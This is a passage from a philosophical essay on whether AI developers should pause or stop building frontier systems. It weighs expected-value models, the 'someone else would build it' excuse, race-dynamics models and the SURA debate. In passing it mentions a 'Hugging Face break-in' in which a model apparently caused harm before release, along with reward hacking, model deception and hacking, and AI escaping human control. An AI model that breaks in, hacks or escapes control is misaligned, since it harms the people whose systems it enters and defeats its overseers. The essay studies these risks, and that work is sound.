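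Jones compares using AI now with never using it, with the surprising result that caring more about future generations can make a large risk more acceptable. If AI would double everyone's lifespan, and future people count fully, a risk of up to 50% is worth taking, because otherwise every later generation would live half as long. Bostrom reached the opposite conclusion in 2003 because he compared acting now with acting later. Jones notes that waiting may be best while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) added pauses to the model, and a correction to its code in August 2025 showed that pausing was best in some cases.

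### What existing models can still provide

The argument for refraining applies only to systems more capable than today's, but these calculations count everything that advanced AI could do as lost by refraining. As 80,000 Hours points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), people could keep using current models and finding new uses for them, and these models alone could transform science and medicine.

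One proposal would build this distinction into hardware. Members of the group behind it describe a "hardwired pause" in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved ones. Two of them told Nautilus, in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, that training might stop for about ten years while people kept using the existing models.

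Forecasts of how much medicine could gain from more capable models come mostly from people who want to slow down, and nobody knows how many of the hoped-for cures need such models. If existing models would bring a third of the reduction in deaths anyway, the break-even figure for a year's delay falls from 0.75 to 0.5 points.

Medical progress also reduces what people lose by waiting. In one of Bostrom's examples, people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then expose them to less risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

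Someone can expect great benefits from AI and still want to slow its development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), says he believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He nevertheless thinks developers must improve their models more slowly.

### Whether a pause would ever end

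Waiting would lose far more if it prevented superintelligence than if it delayed it by ten years. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, posted on 30 November 2026, the forum writer wolajacy argued that a pause now would probably cause an "AI winter", a long collapse of interest and funding, and that superintelligence might then never arrive. wolajacy attributed AI progress to cheaper computing and rising investment, and argued that investors scare easily, so it would be hard to bring them back once they had left. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

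Bostrom worries for another reason that a pause could become permanent. He compares an endless pause to a swimmer who means to get into the cold water but puts it off each day. The same thing could happen without procrastination if the decision always belongs to people who are neither very old nor very ill, since each group may prefer to wait a few more decades.

On Bostrom's simple figures, a pause with even a modest chance of becoming permanent must cut the risk of extinction substantially to be worthwhile. If launching now carries a 20% risk of extinction, it leaves 0.8 × 1,400 = 1,120 expected years of life. A pause with a 10% chance of never ending would have to cut that risk to about 11% to do as well, even ignoring everyone who dies during the pause. Concern for the distant future doesn't remove the problem, because a permanent pause might limit humanity's potential forever and so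 count as an existential catastrophe.

But wolajacy's argument supports a long delay better than a permanent one. Computing would keep getting cheaper, so restarting would take less investment each year. AI research also recovered from the winters of the 1970s and late 1980s. A legal ban is more worrying than a slump, because a law doesn't lapse when investors regain confidence. The hardwired pause would also phase out the existing training chips, so restarting would take time even after governments agreed to it.

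The argument for refraining does at least set a condition for ending a pause, which is that developers can give an adequate specification.

### Other people's benefits

Bostrom's comparison with surgery leaves out consent, which a patient can refuse. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

People also stand to gain different amounts. Suppose that AI would add 20 years to everyone's life if it did not cause extinction. Launching it would raise the life expectancy of a woman of 80 with eight years left if the risk of extinction were below 71%. For a woman of 20 with 60 years left, the risk would have to be below 25%. At a risk of 40%, launching would raise the older woman's life expectancy but lower the younger woman's.

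Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and can't wait as long. This is a serious point, but it assumes that the benefits will reach these people, which the developer can't promise on its own.

Averages can also hide how a benefit is shared. Bostrom suggests in a footnote that the risk could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a 90% chance that everyone dies is equivalent in the simple model to a plan that certainly kills 90% of people so that the survivors can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the plan. Jones notes that such cases are also equivalent in his own model, and that many people would not consider them so.

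Drug regulation is a more familiar comparison. Regulators keep new drugs off the market until companies have tested them, although some patients die waiting. Few people think a company wrongs those patients by finishing its trials, but it would wrong its customers if it sold them an untested drug that killed them. Anyone who finds this distinction convincing has good reason to accept P3, even if the expected benefits of AI are large. Someone who cares only about expected outcomes has to rely on the break-even figures, which favour waiting only while it makes AI safer quickly enough.

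### What developers learn by building

One argument against waiting is that people can't learn how to make capable systems safe without building them. Amodei makes this argument against the pause proposed in 2023. Models at that time couldn't act coherently in the world or do much deceiving or hacking, so studying their alignment risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He considers today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

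Amodei is right that no 2023 model could have carried out the Hugging Face break-in, which did much to change his mind. But some of the relevant knowledge is much older. Wiener described the basic problem with badly chosen objectives in 1960, and Skalse and colleagues had defined reward hacking mathematically by 2022.

The argument also has no obvious stopping point, since somebody in 2029 could compare the models of 2026 to bacteria. And it gives a developer little reason to build the next model now if researchers still have plenty to learn from the current ones.

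Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later relies on a similar idea. In his main examples, he assumes that the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months after a system is ready, and then at 25% a year for another year. In his model, a catastrophe can also happen only at launch, although a system can do harm before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Researchers may learn the most in the first months with a new system, but those months could also be dangerous.

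A late pause also requires good timing. *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues that nobody can stop development exactly when it becomes necessary, and that pausing once would make people more likely to pause again. Bostrom fears that an early pause would seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again. There is little evidence about which effect is larger, but the difficulty of timing a halt is a good reason not to plan on a last-minute one.

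How much a year of waiting is worth also depends on how much AI can help with safety research. Bostrom suggests that researchers could use a finished system to speed up the work of making it safe. If existing models can already do some of this work, a pause could achieve more than the same period did a few years ago.

Models are likely to help most where researchers can measure whether a method has worked. Researchers have no such measure for deciding which problems matter or whether a safeguard will hold in an untested situation, and adequate specification depends on both. Building a more capable model in the hope that it would judge these questions better would be risky, because people would have to rely on its judgement before they could check it.

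### Climbing higher before the fall

Learning a little about safety could even make things worse. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk, which would improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will let her climb high enough that the fall could kill her, so it would be wrong to give it to her.

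They apply this reasoning to AI in four premises:

- A safety failure will happen.
- The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

Cappelen and colleagues present a puzzle whose conclusion is that people should not provide AI safety measures at all, and they think the obvious answers to it are weak. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and near-perfect safety is far harder to achieve than ordinary safety. If AI itself improves the safeguards, they may still lag behind the danger for a while, and one such period could be enough for a catastrophe.

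Whether safety measures reduce expected deaths can depend on when developers stop building more capable AI. Suppose that a failure of the first generation would kill 10,000 people, that a failure of each later generation would kill ten times as many as the one before, and that development ends at the first failure. Suppose also that safety measures reduce each generation's chance of failing from 50% to 10%. If developers stop after three generations, the measures reduce expected deaths from 155,000 to 91,000. If they continue to a fifth, the measures raise expected deaths from about 3.9 million to 7.4 million, because development is much more likely to reach the generations that can kill millions.

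The argument is therefore a better reason to set a limit in advance than to abandon safety research. People can also learn from small failures before the stakes rise, as Amodei did from the Hugging Face break-in. But better safeguards won't help a developer that treats every successful safeguard as permission to build the next model, unless it is willing to stop.

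## Whether it excuses a developer that someone else would build the system

A developer willing to stop may still ask what stopping would achieve. If a rival would soon build the same system, the public seems to face the same danger either way. People who use this replacement excuse often add that the rival would be less careful. But that is a separate claim about the outcome, and the excuse should work without it, so suppose the rival would be equally careful.

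"Someone else would build it" can mean that stopping would change nothing, that it would change only when the system is built, or that it would change only who builds it. These claims need different answers, and the third is the oldest puzzle.

### George and the weapons laboratory

Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, described a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate, is in poor health and can't find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. The older man points out that the research will go on without George, and that the next candidate would pursue it with more zeal.

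Suppose the next candidate would work as hard as George. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their outcomes alone, then has no reason to care which of them does the research. The salary could still matter, but the other candidate may need it just as badly. The fact that someone else would do the research therefore gives George no reason to take the job, and at most removes a reason to refuse it.

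This is awkward for AI developers, because a rival that would create the same danger would also produce the same medicines. If there is a 95% chance that a rival would build an equivalent system at the same time, a developer that stopped would avert only a twentieth of the expected harm, but would also forgo only a twentieth of the expected benefit. If the full harm outweighs the full benefit, a twentieth of the harm still outweighs a twentieth of the benefit. The developer's loss of profit doesn't shrink in this way, because that profit would go to the rival. So the claim that one company's stopping would deprive the world of too many cures largely contradicts the claim that someone else would build the system anyway.

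Williams mainly objected to the view that people are just as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. In his second example, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but if a visitor named Jim kills one of them, the captain will free the rest. If Jim refuses and the captain tells him, "you leave me with no alternative", the captain is lying. The deaths may be an outcome of Jim's refusal, but Jim didn't make the captain's men shoot. Likewise, a company that builds a system after its rival has declined to do so has made its own decision.

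Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot, but that it would be wrong to tell George to take the job. George may have built his life around opposing these weapons, and Williams found it absurd to expect him to give that up because other people's plans have made his refusal useless. This argument is a good defence of an engineer who resigns over AI. It is less useful for criticising a company, which has no life to build around a conviction, or an engineer who never objected to the work.

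### What a refusal can change

The philosopher Jonathan Glover (1975) pointed out in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* that this excuse would also cover hired killers and gas chamber guards, since somebody will always take those jobs. But Glover defended a consequentialist view, and he thought that people who share it would find the excuse very hard to refute.

Glover didn't think that asking "What if everyone did that?" rebuts the excuse that someone else would do the work. If every scientist took a weapons job only when an equally able replacement was waiting, there would be no more weapons than if they had all refused and the replacements had stepped in. A cruder version of the test, which ignores what other people will actually do, can end in disaster. A country might disarm because it would be best if every country did, and then be destroyed because no other country had.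 Anyone who argues for a unilateral stop simply because a coordinated pause would be good risks the same mistake.

Glover looked instead at the side effects of refusing. A scientist who turns down a job in weapons research can look for more useful research, which the other candidate might never have done. He can also campaign against the weapons without looking like a hypocrite. And his refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, whereas the other candidate, if rejected, would only have complained about the job market. Such effects can feed on themselves in what Glover called spirals, as in a run on a currency, where each person who sells makes the next more nervous.

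He admitted that the side effects might be too small to matter for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects. They would have mattered for someone like Bertrand Russell, because people paid attention to what he did. A frontier developer is much more like Russell, since its employees, its investors and several governments would notice within the day if it stopped. It is hard to know how many of them would follow its example, and even the physicists who left weapons work are only a partial guide.

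Glover was less sympathetic to what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that a lie may come into the world, but not through him. Glover objected that someone who refuses on this ground may be keeping his own hands clean while others suffer for it. This objection is serious in Jim's case, where refusing means that nineteen more people die, but it is much weaker when the substitute is no worse. A developer that refuses on principle may then achieve nothing, but the loss falls mostly on the developer itself.

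### Two gunmen and a race

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment. Either shot alone would have killed him, so neither gunman made any difference. If only the effects of single acts mattered, neither would have done wrong, which is absurd. Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that *together* harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. The people responsible are the smallest group who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which excludes innocent bystanders.

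This fits an AI race better than it fits George's case. There is only one job, so if George takes it, the other candidate does no weapons research there, and it is hard to see what the two of them have done together. Several AI developers, by contrast, build at once, and if one goes ahead, its rivals usually do too.

In that situation, the developer's system often adds to the other system rather than replacing it. Independent risks add up across companies just as they do across one company's releases, so the second developer can't excuse itself by pointing to the first. The excuse is stronger if both systems share a flaw and either would cause the same disaster, but then the developers are in the same position as the two gunmen.

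Parfit later changed his mind. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that he had been mistaken to think we ever need to appeal to what people together do. He now said that although the gunmen together acted wrongly, neither did so individually in the objective sense, which depends on all the facts. Whether each deserves blame depends on what he had reason to believe:

- If neither gunman knew about the other, each tried to kill a man and is as guilty as a murderer.
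- If they agreed beforehand that both would shoot, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because he made it likelier that the other would shoot.
- If there was no agreement, but each was certain that the other would shoot, the verdict depends on why they did it. They might have wanted to shield each other from responsibility, for example, and that motive may deserve blame.

This is more lenient than the view in the book, but it still doesn't give developers much of an excuse, because they are rarely certain what their rivals will do. If there is a 5% chance that nobody else would build a system, and a 1% risk that the system would kill all eight billion people, stopping would avert four million expected deaths. Developers also influence each other. A company that announces it will build the system no matter what happens makes it easier for its rivals to say the same, even though they have made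 no agreement.

### Six months later

Often a developer can truthfully claim only that stopping would delay the system. Suppose one company could launch a system in January and an equally careful rival could launch an equivalent in July. Launching in January carries a 10% risk of human extinction. Safety research on existing models reduces that risk by a tenth each year, so launching in July would carry a risk of about 9.5%.

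That reduction is worth about 41 million expected lives. About 30 million people die in an ordinary six months, so the delay would be worthwhile even if the system would have ended all deaths immediately. If the starting risk were 5%, or the delay lasted a year, deaths during the delay could outnumber the expected lives saved. Even at 5%, tens of millions of lives would still depend on whether the six-month delay happened.

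The example assumes that the rival keeps to its schedule. The rival might launch sooner if it hired the first company's engineers, or later if it no longer had anyone to race.

A company's place in the race also matters. Suppose five companies would be ready to build the system at six-month intervals. The first can delay it by six months if it stops alone, but the fifth can't delay it at all unless the other four stop. So the claim that stopping would change nothing is more believable from a company well behind than from the leader. If the first four all stop, the system is delayed by at least two years, and the fifth company alone decides whether it gets built.

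Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) argues that people underrate the importance of even small changes in when more capable AI arrives. Conjecture, an AI company concerned with safety, was replying to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had defended research into training models on human ratings, partly by arguing that others would increasingly have done it anyway.

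Conjecture answered that what seems obvious to one researcher may not be obvious to the rest. Its best example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user has a model write out its reasoning before it answers. A small group of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about this technique early on. Others did eventually find it, but it took a few years to become widely known. Companies then began training models to do it, which made the models more capable.

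That delay would probably be shorter now, because AI companies face a lot of competition in 2026. Conjecture itself notes that markets become efficient only under heavy competition, and that AI companies faced little before ChatGPT.

Its other argument is that when progress is exponential, a small early gain brings every later stage forward, including the first system that could kill everyone. Suppose capability doubles every year and one company's discovery adds a one-off 10%. Every later stage then arrives about 50 days sooner. If ten companies each add 10% and each dismisses its own contribution as trivial, later stages arrive more than 16 months sooner.

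Glover illustrated this kind of reasoning with a story. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The bandits feel guilty, so the next week each takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers have no lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm.

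Conjecture's argument depends on the early lead lasting. If progress mostly follows the falling cost of computing, an early discovery might leave less to discover later. Christiano also feared that if researchers held back, unused potential would build up and people would be less prepared when someone released it. Conjecture replied that using up that potential is the same as discovering new capabilities sooner. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether a sudden jump later would be worse. Conjecture's graph of the effect is also hypothetical, so it illustrates how a small push could matter but doesn't measure how much it does.

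### Mice, leprosy and ten rounds

Conjecture also warned that people gain money and prestige by finding reasons to build, so a merely plausible reason should not be enough. Experiments can help show when people accept such reasons, but not whether the reasons are good.

In 2012 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech ran a study in Bonn with 787 participants, some of whom chose between 10 euros and the life of a mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that were due to be gassed, and the researchers bought and looked after the ones that participants saved. Of 124 people who decided alone, 46% took the money. In another version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split 20 euros, and a mouse died if they reached a deal. Over ten rounds, 72% of the 36 sellers were willing at least once to accept 10 euros or less. In their 2013 paper, Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode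 moral values.

This two-person market didn't test the replacement excuse, because either trader could save the mouse by refusing to deal. The traders also had ten rounds, while the people deciding alone had one. In *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020) separated the effect of trading from the effect of repetition in a study of 666 people in Zurich. Participants could take a share of 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the researchers would not donate 60 francs for a leprosy patient's surgery in India. The table gives the proportion willing to give up the donation for 10 francs or less.

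| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% of 102 | 69.4% of 98 |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% of 98 | 74.5% of 106 |

The market made no significant difference, but repetition made a large one. Part of the increase arises because the ten-round figures use each person's least generous choice, and ten rounds give people more chances to be selfish. Using each person's median choice instead gives about 57% in both ten-round groups, still well above 42%.

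Most people in the ten-round solitary group changed their price at least once. Bartling and colleagues suggest that a generous choice in one round may have made people feel entitled to a selfish one in another. Developers also face the same decision with each new model. A company that delayed its last release for safety reasons might feel entitled to hurry the next one, though an experiment with students and small sums is weak evidence for this.

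Falk, Neuber and Szech tested a situation closer to the replacement excuse in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). People in groups of eight all decided at the same time whether to take money, and eight mice died if even one member took it. People were significantly more likely to take the money than when each decided alone about one mouse, mainly because they didn't expect their own choice to be decisive.

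If each of the other seven had a 46% chance of taking the money, as in the earlier study, the chance that all seven would refuse was only 1.3%. A participant who refused would therefore save about a tenth of a mouse on average, compared with a whole mouse when deciding alone. A consequentialist could fairly say that the reason for refusing had become much weaker. But if all eight people followed this reasoning, all eight mice would die, even though about half of the group would have spared a mouse when deciding alone.

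Bartling and Özdemir tested the excuse in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017). They compared situations where another participant could take the selfish option if the first person declined it with situations where nobody else could. People behaved more selfishly when somebody else could take their place, but only where no social norm clearly classed the selfish act as immoral.

A norm seems to stop "someone else would have done it" from adding to the temptation, but it doesn't remove the temptation itself. In the leprosy study, 61 of the 62 people in a separate group said that most others would call it inappropriate to take 20 francs at the cost of the donation. Yet 62% of the participants who decided alone in a single round were willing to take 20 francs or less.

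### When every company says it

If these results carry over to AI, the excuse should be most popular where people disagree about whether building the system is wrong, as they do now. Each time a well-known company says that it must build because others will, building looks more normal, which weakens the norm against it for the next company. The statement also gives that company better evidence that others will build, so the prediction comes true partly because everyone makes it.

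Competition needn't have this effect. Bartling and Weber (2013), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, found that socially responsible behaviour was slightly less common in experimental markets than when people decided individually, but that it generally held up when competition between sellers increased. However, a frontier developer that stops might lose its investors and most of its staff, while a laboratory seller who behaves well loses only a few francs.

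Each company may be right that it can't change the outcome by itself, even though all of them together plainly could. Parfit concluded from cases like this that someone who has done the best he could alone should also ask whether he belongs to a group that could have done better. If he could have persuaded the group to do better, he ought to have done so. Parfit also described a way to start, in which each member promises to do the better thing if all the others make the same promise.

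For AI developers, that promise is a conditional pause, an offer to stop building if their rivals also stop. A company loses very little by making the offer if its rivals refuse, and if they accept, it no longer has its excuse for building. If a company says it builds only because others would, it should therefore be eager to make the offer and to help work out how each side could check that the others were keeping their word. If it won't, it probably has another reason for building.

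## Whether the outcome is worse if careful developers stop

If a developer offers to stop on the condition that its rivals do too, and they refuse, it can argue that they are less careful and that the public is therefore safer while it stays in the race. Anthropic gave a similar reason in 2026 when it weakened its pledge to pause. This is a stronger defence than the replacement excuse because, if it is right, stopping would do harm, not just fail to do good. But it depends on how the rivals would behave after the careful developer left, which may differ from how they behave now.

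### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

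A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They all choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so it gains *se* × ε/µ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, at

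*s* = µ/(*en*)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 1, which means that dropping every precaution can make up for the largest possible difference in capability.

| Teams | *e* = 1, capabilities unknown | *e* = 1, capabilities public | *e* = 0.5, capabilities unknown | *e* = 0.5, capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
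| 3 | 67% | 75% | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

In all these cases, extra teams and extra enmity raise the risk. So does letting teams know each other's capabilities, because a leader who can see a rival close behind takes fewer precautions. Extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. With µ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

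In the model, going from three teams to two usually makes the race safer, which seems to favour stopping. But every team has the same enmity and chooses its precautions by the same rule, so a team's departure doesn't remove an unusually careful developer from the race.

A developer can't easily claim to be both much more careful than its rivals and just as likely to win, unless caution barely slows it down or it started well ahead. Suppose one team in the model always chooses complete safety and its only rival chooses a safety level of 0.5. With µ at 1, the careful team wins only if its capability is more than 0.5 higher, which happens one time in eight. Even with µ at 3, it wins only about 35% of the time.

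### Whether rivals would slow down too

Those teams choose once and can't respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two profit-seeking firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, more slowly than a firm moving at full speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, there is some chance of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

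The firms might both race. Or they might pace themselves, with the leader waiting for its rival and both then advancing only as fast as safety does. Either pattern can last only if neither firm would gain by departing from it. In one of the paper's examples, safety advances at half a firm's top speed, and a firm's own progress raises its profits twice as fast as its rival's progress lowers them. The outcome then depends on how dangerous racing is, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a constant rate of disaster:

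- Below a rate of 0.5, permanent pacing can't last.
- Between 0.5 and 1, either pattern can last.
- Above 1, pacing can last and permanent racing can't.

At a rate of 0.9, two level firms would each value their future profits about 16% more if both paced than if both raced. But a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does loses about 1.5%. Whether slowing down leads to a small loss or a large gain therefore depends on whether the rival then slows down too. Above the upper limit, the leader gains from a brief slowdown even if its rival keeps racing, because the safe period is worth more than the lost lead.

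On this model, the more dangerous rivals think racing is, the more likely they are to match a slowdown. This makes it harder for a developer that warns the public of a grave danger to argue that no competitor would ever slow down. The developer may still be right about its competitors if they don't believe in the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh also found that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress until they release a product, since a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found that races become more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities. These results conflict less than they seem to, because seeing a close rival tempts a team with only one decision to make to take more risk, whereas firms that can respond to each other need to see whether their rivals are also holding back.

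*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports laboratory evidence that supports a similar conclusion. Participants played a simplified race in which unsafe development was faster. They took their opponent's previous choice into account, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. If a leading company stopped, its rivals would no longer be falling behind it, so they might take fewer risks. But they would still be racing each other, and a game between volunteers can't show how much less risk a company's board would take.

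### Building alone and stopping alone

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider several agents who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can take a step that affects the rest. If each relies on its own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best, because only one agent has to misjudge it. To counter this "unilateralist's curse", they propose a principle of conformity that discourages people from acting alone.

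Suppose that building a certain system would do more harm than good, and that each of five purely well-meaning developers has an independent 20% chance of wrongly concluding that it would do more good than harm. The chance that at least one of them builds it is 67%. Real developers also have a financial reason to reach the optimistic conclusion.

The unilateralist's curse is mainly a warning against building alone, because a single company can build a dangerous system, but its decision to stop doesn't prevent the others from building.

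The unilateralist's curse can apply to stopping as well, if a careful developer's departure would let a careless one take the lead. Any careful developer could then harm everyone by leaving. If four careful developers each had an independent 20% chance of wrongly thinking that their departure would help, the chance that at least one would leave is 59%. A developer that followed the principle of conformity would ask what others thought before leaving, but it isn't obvious whose opinion should count. Its competitors have mostly decided to stay, but they have an interest in the answer, and the people exposed to the risk might disagree with them.

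Stopping by mistake is also easier to undo than building by mistake. A company that stops can start again, though it will have fallen behind its competitors, but nobody can recall a system that has escaped human control. So the curse is a reason for a developer to consult others before stopping and to stop reversibly, but it is only a weak reason to keep building in the meantime.

### The arithmetic of staying

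Suppose a careful developer has a 40% chance of being the first to build a dangerously capable system. If it gets there first, the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and if a rival does, the risk is 30%. If the careful developer stays in the race, the total risk is

0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%

If the careful developer leaves, a rival will build the system, so the world becomes safer only if leaving lowers the rivals' risk below 22%. In general, the rivals' risk has to fall by more than *q* × (rivals' risk − careful developer's risk), where *q* is the careful developer's chance of building the system first.

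| Chance that the careful developer is first | Its risk | Rivals' risk | Total risk if it stays | Fall in rivals' risk needed to justify leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 30% | 22% | 8 points |
| 10% | 10% | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| 40% | 25% | 30% | 28% | 2 points |
| 80% | 10% | 30% | 14% | 16 points |

The case for staying is strong only for a developer that is both likely to be first and much safer than its rivals. If a developer is only somewhat safer, or is unlikely to be first, its leaving would improve the outcome even if it made its rivals behave only slightly better.

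If the first row is right and leaving would change nothing, staying saves 640 million lives in expectation. The developer would then be more like Jim than George, since refusing would have victims. Everyone exposed would also prefer a 22% risk to a 30% one, so even someone who weighs each person's complaint separately could favour staying. But a 10% risk is far from "very low", so the developer would still fail the revised P1. It would have to argue that refraining is the worse wrong, which P3 denies, and that argument would work only if the rivals' risk stayed high after it left.

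Less competition might lower the rivals' risk. In the race model with *e* at 1 and capabilities unknown, going from three teams to two cuts the risk by a quarter. The same proportional cut would take the rivals' risk from 30% to 22.5%, which is almost enough to justify leaving. Their risk would fall only to about 27% if the teams know each other's capabilities, and only to about 28% if capabilities are unknown and the number of teams goes from five to four. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason to expect an improvement. Hurried developers spend less time with systems at each level of capability, so they can expect to have learned less about safety when they reach the next.

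However, stopping might harm the careful developer's safety research. The forum post *ai pause will likely backfire* points out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, safety researchers had no general-purpose system to study and worked mainly on theory and toy experiments. A developer that stopped would know less each year about its rivals' newest models, and the rivals might have fewer good safety methods to copy. But the developer could keep studying its existing models and move people from capability work to safety.

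A careful developer that stops might also lose influence. Anthropic's strategy relies partly on what Amodei calls a race to the top, in which a company shows that good practices are possible and competition pushes others to adopt them. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. Mowshowitz finds this believable but replies that Anthropic also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that it could set an example from second place. His reply seems good, because if influence comes from attracting good staff, a company needs to be a desirable employer, not necessarily the one with the most capable model.

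Public alarm could matter more than any of these, and it is harder to predict. In *The Curve Bends You* (October 2026), Mowshowitz credited the Hugging Face break-in and events around it with frightening laboratory staff and alerting the public and Washington. A leading company that stopped because it thought its own work too dangerous might have a similar effect, though the events Mowshowitz described began with an accident, not a company's decision. Some people in AI safety worry that an alarmed public would make wild demands. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Grace says she thinks this danger is small, and that stopping too little would be far worse than stopping too much.

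Alarm would greatly reduce the risk only if governments acted on it. *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes the report behind the hardwired pause, which concludes that a pause of at least ten years is feasible. But the report assumes that leaders would want to pause if they were confident that others were pausing too. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, tells Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that a treaty to pause AI is a non-starter because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to negotiate only after an AI incident that kills people. If he is right, one company's departure probably won't produce an agreement by itself.

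### The argument over SURA

In the autumn of 2026 these questions became the subject of a public quarrel among people who mostly agree about the danger. It began when Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published a post called "Against SURA". The initials stand for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Zvi Mowshowitz, who published a long reply on 2 November, quotes the three demands that Alexander attributes to the strategy's supporters:

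- Companies that take alignment seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them.
- Employees who take it seriously should quit, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on their own, even if others carry on.

Alexander supports working towards a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen. He calls what people do without one Plan C. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, summarises Plan C in four steps. First, the careful companies race to widen their lead over the careless ones. Just before AI becomes dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They then concentrate on making one system as safe as possible. Finally, they release it at the last moment before the careless companies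 catch up.

Alexander complains that SURA would ruin Plan C for a slightly better chance at Plan A. Whether that is a bad trade depends on how good Plan C is. Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would give humanity a 95% chance of survival. A SURA campaign would raise the chance of a pause to 15%, but would also drive careful people out of the industry and so cut the chance of surviving Plan C by a tenth.

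| Chance of surviving Plan C | Overall chance of survival without the campaign | Overall chance with it |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77% | 72% |
| 35% | 41% | 41% |
| 10% | 18.5% | 22% |

Two people could both want a global pause and agree on every other number, yet still disagree about whether careful developers should stop, because one is hopeful about Plan C and the other isn't.

Alexander is fairly hopeful. In an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, he puts the overall chance of doom at 25% and says a really good version of Plan C would have a better than 90% chance of working. That would make the careful developer's risk about 10%, as in the calculation above. But this figure is also a guess, which he reached by roughly halving his first one because a really good Plan C would be a better situation than he expects.

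Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of six to twelve months. Mowshowitz is less certain, but he sees several ways for Plan C to fail. The safety methods might not work even if developers use them well, and he doubts they would. A company that succeeded might still have no good plan for what to do with an aligned superintelligence.

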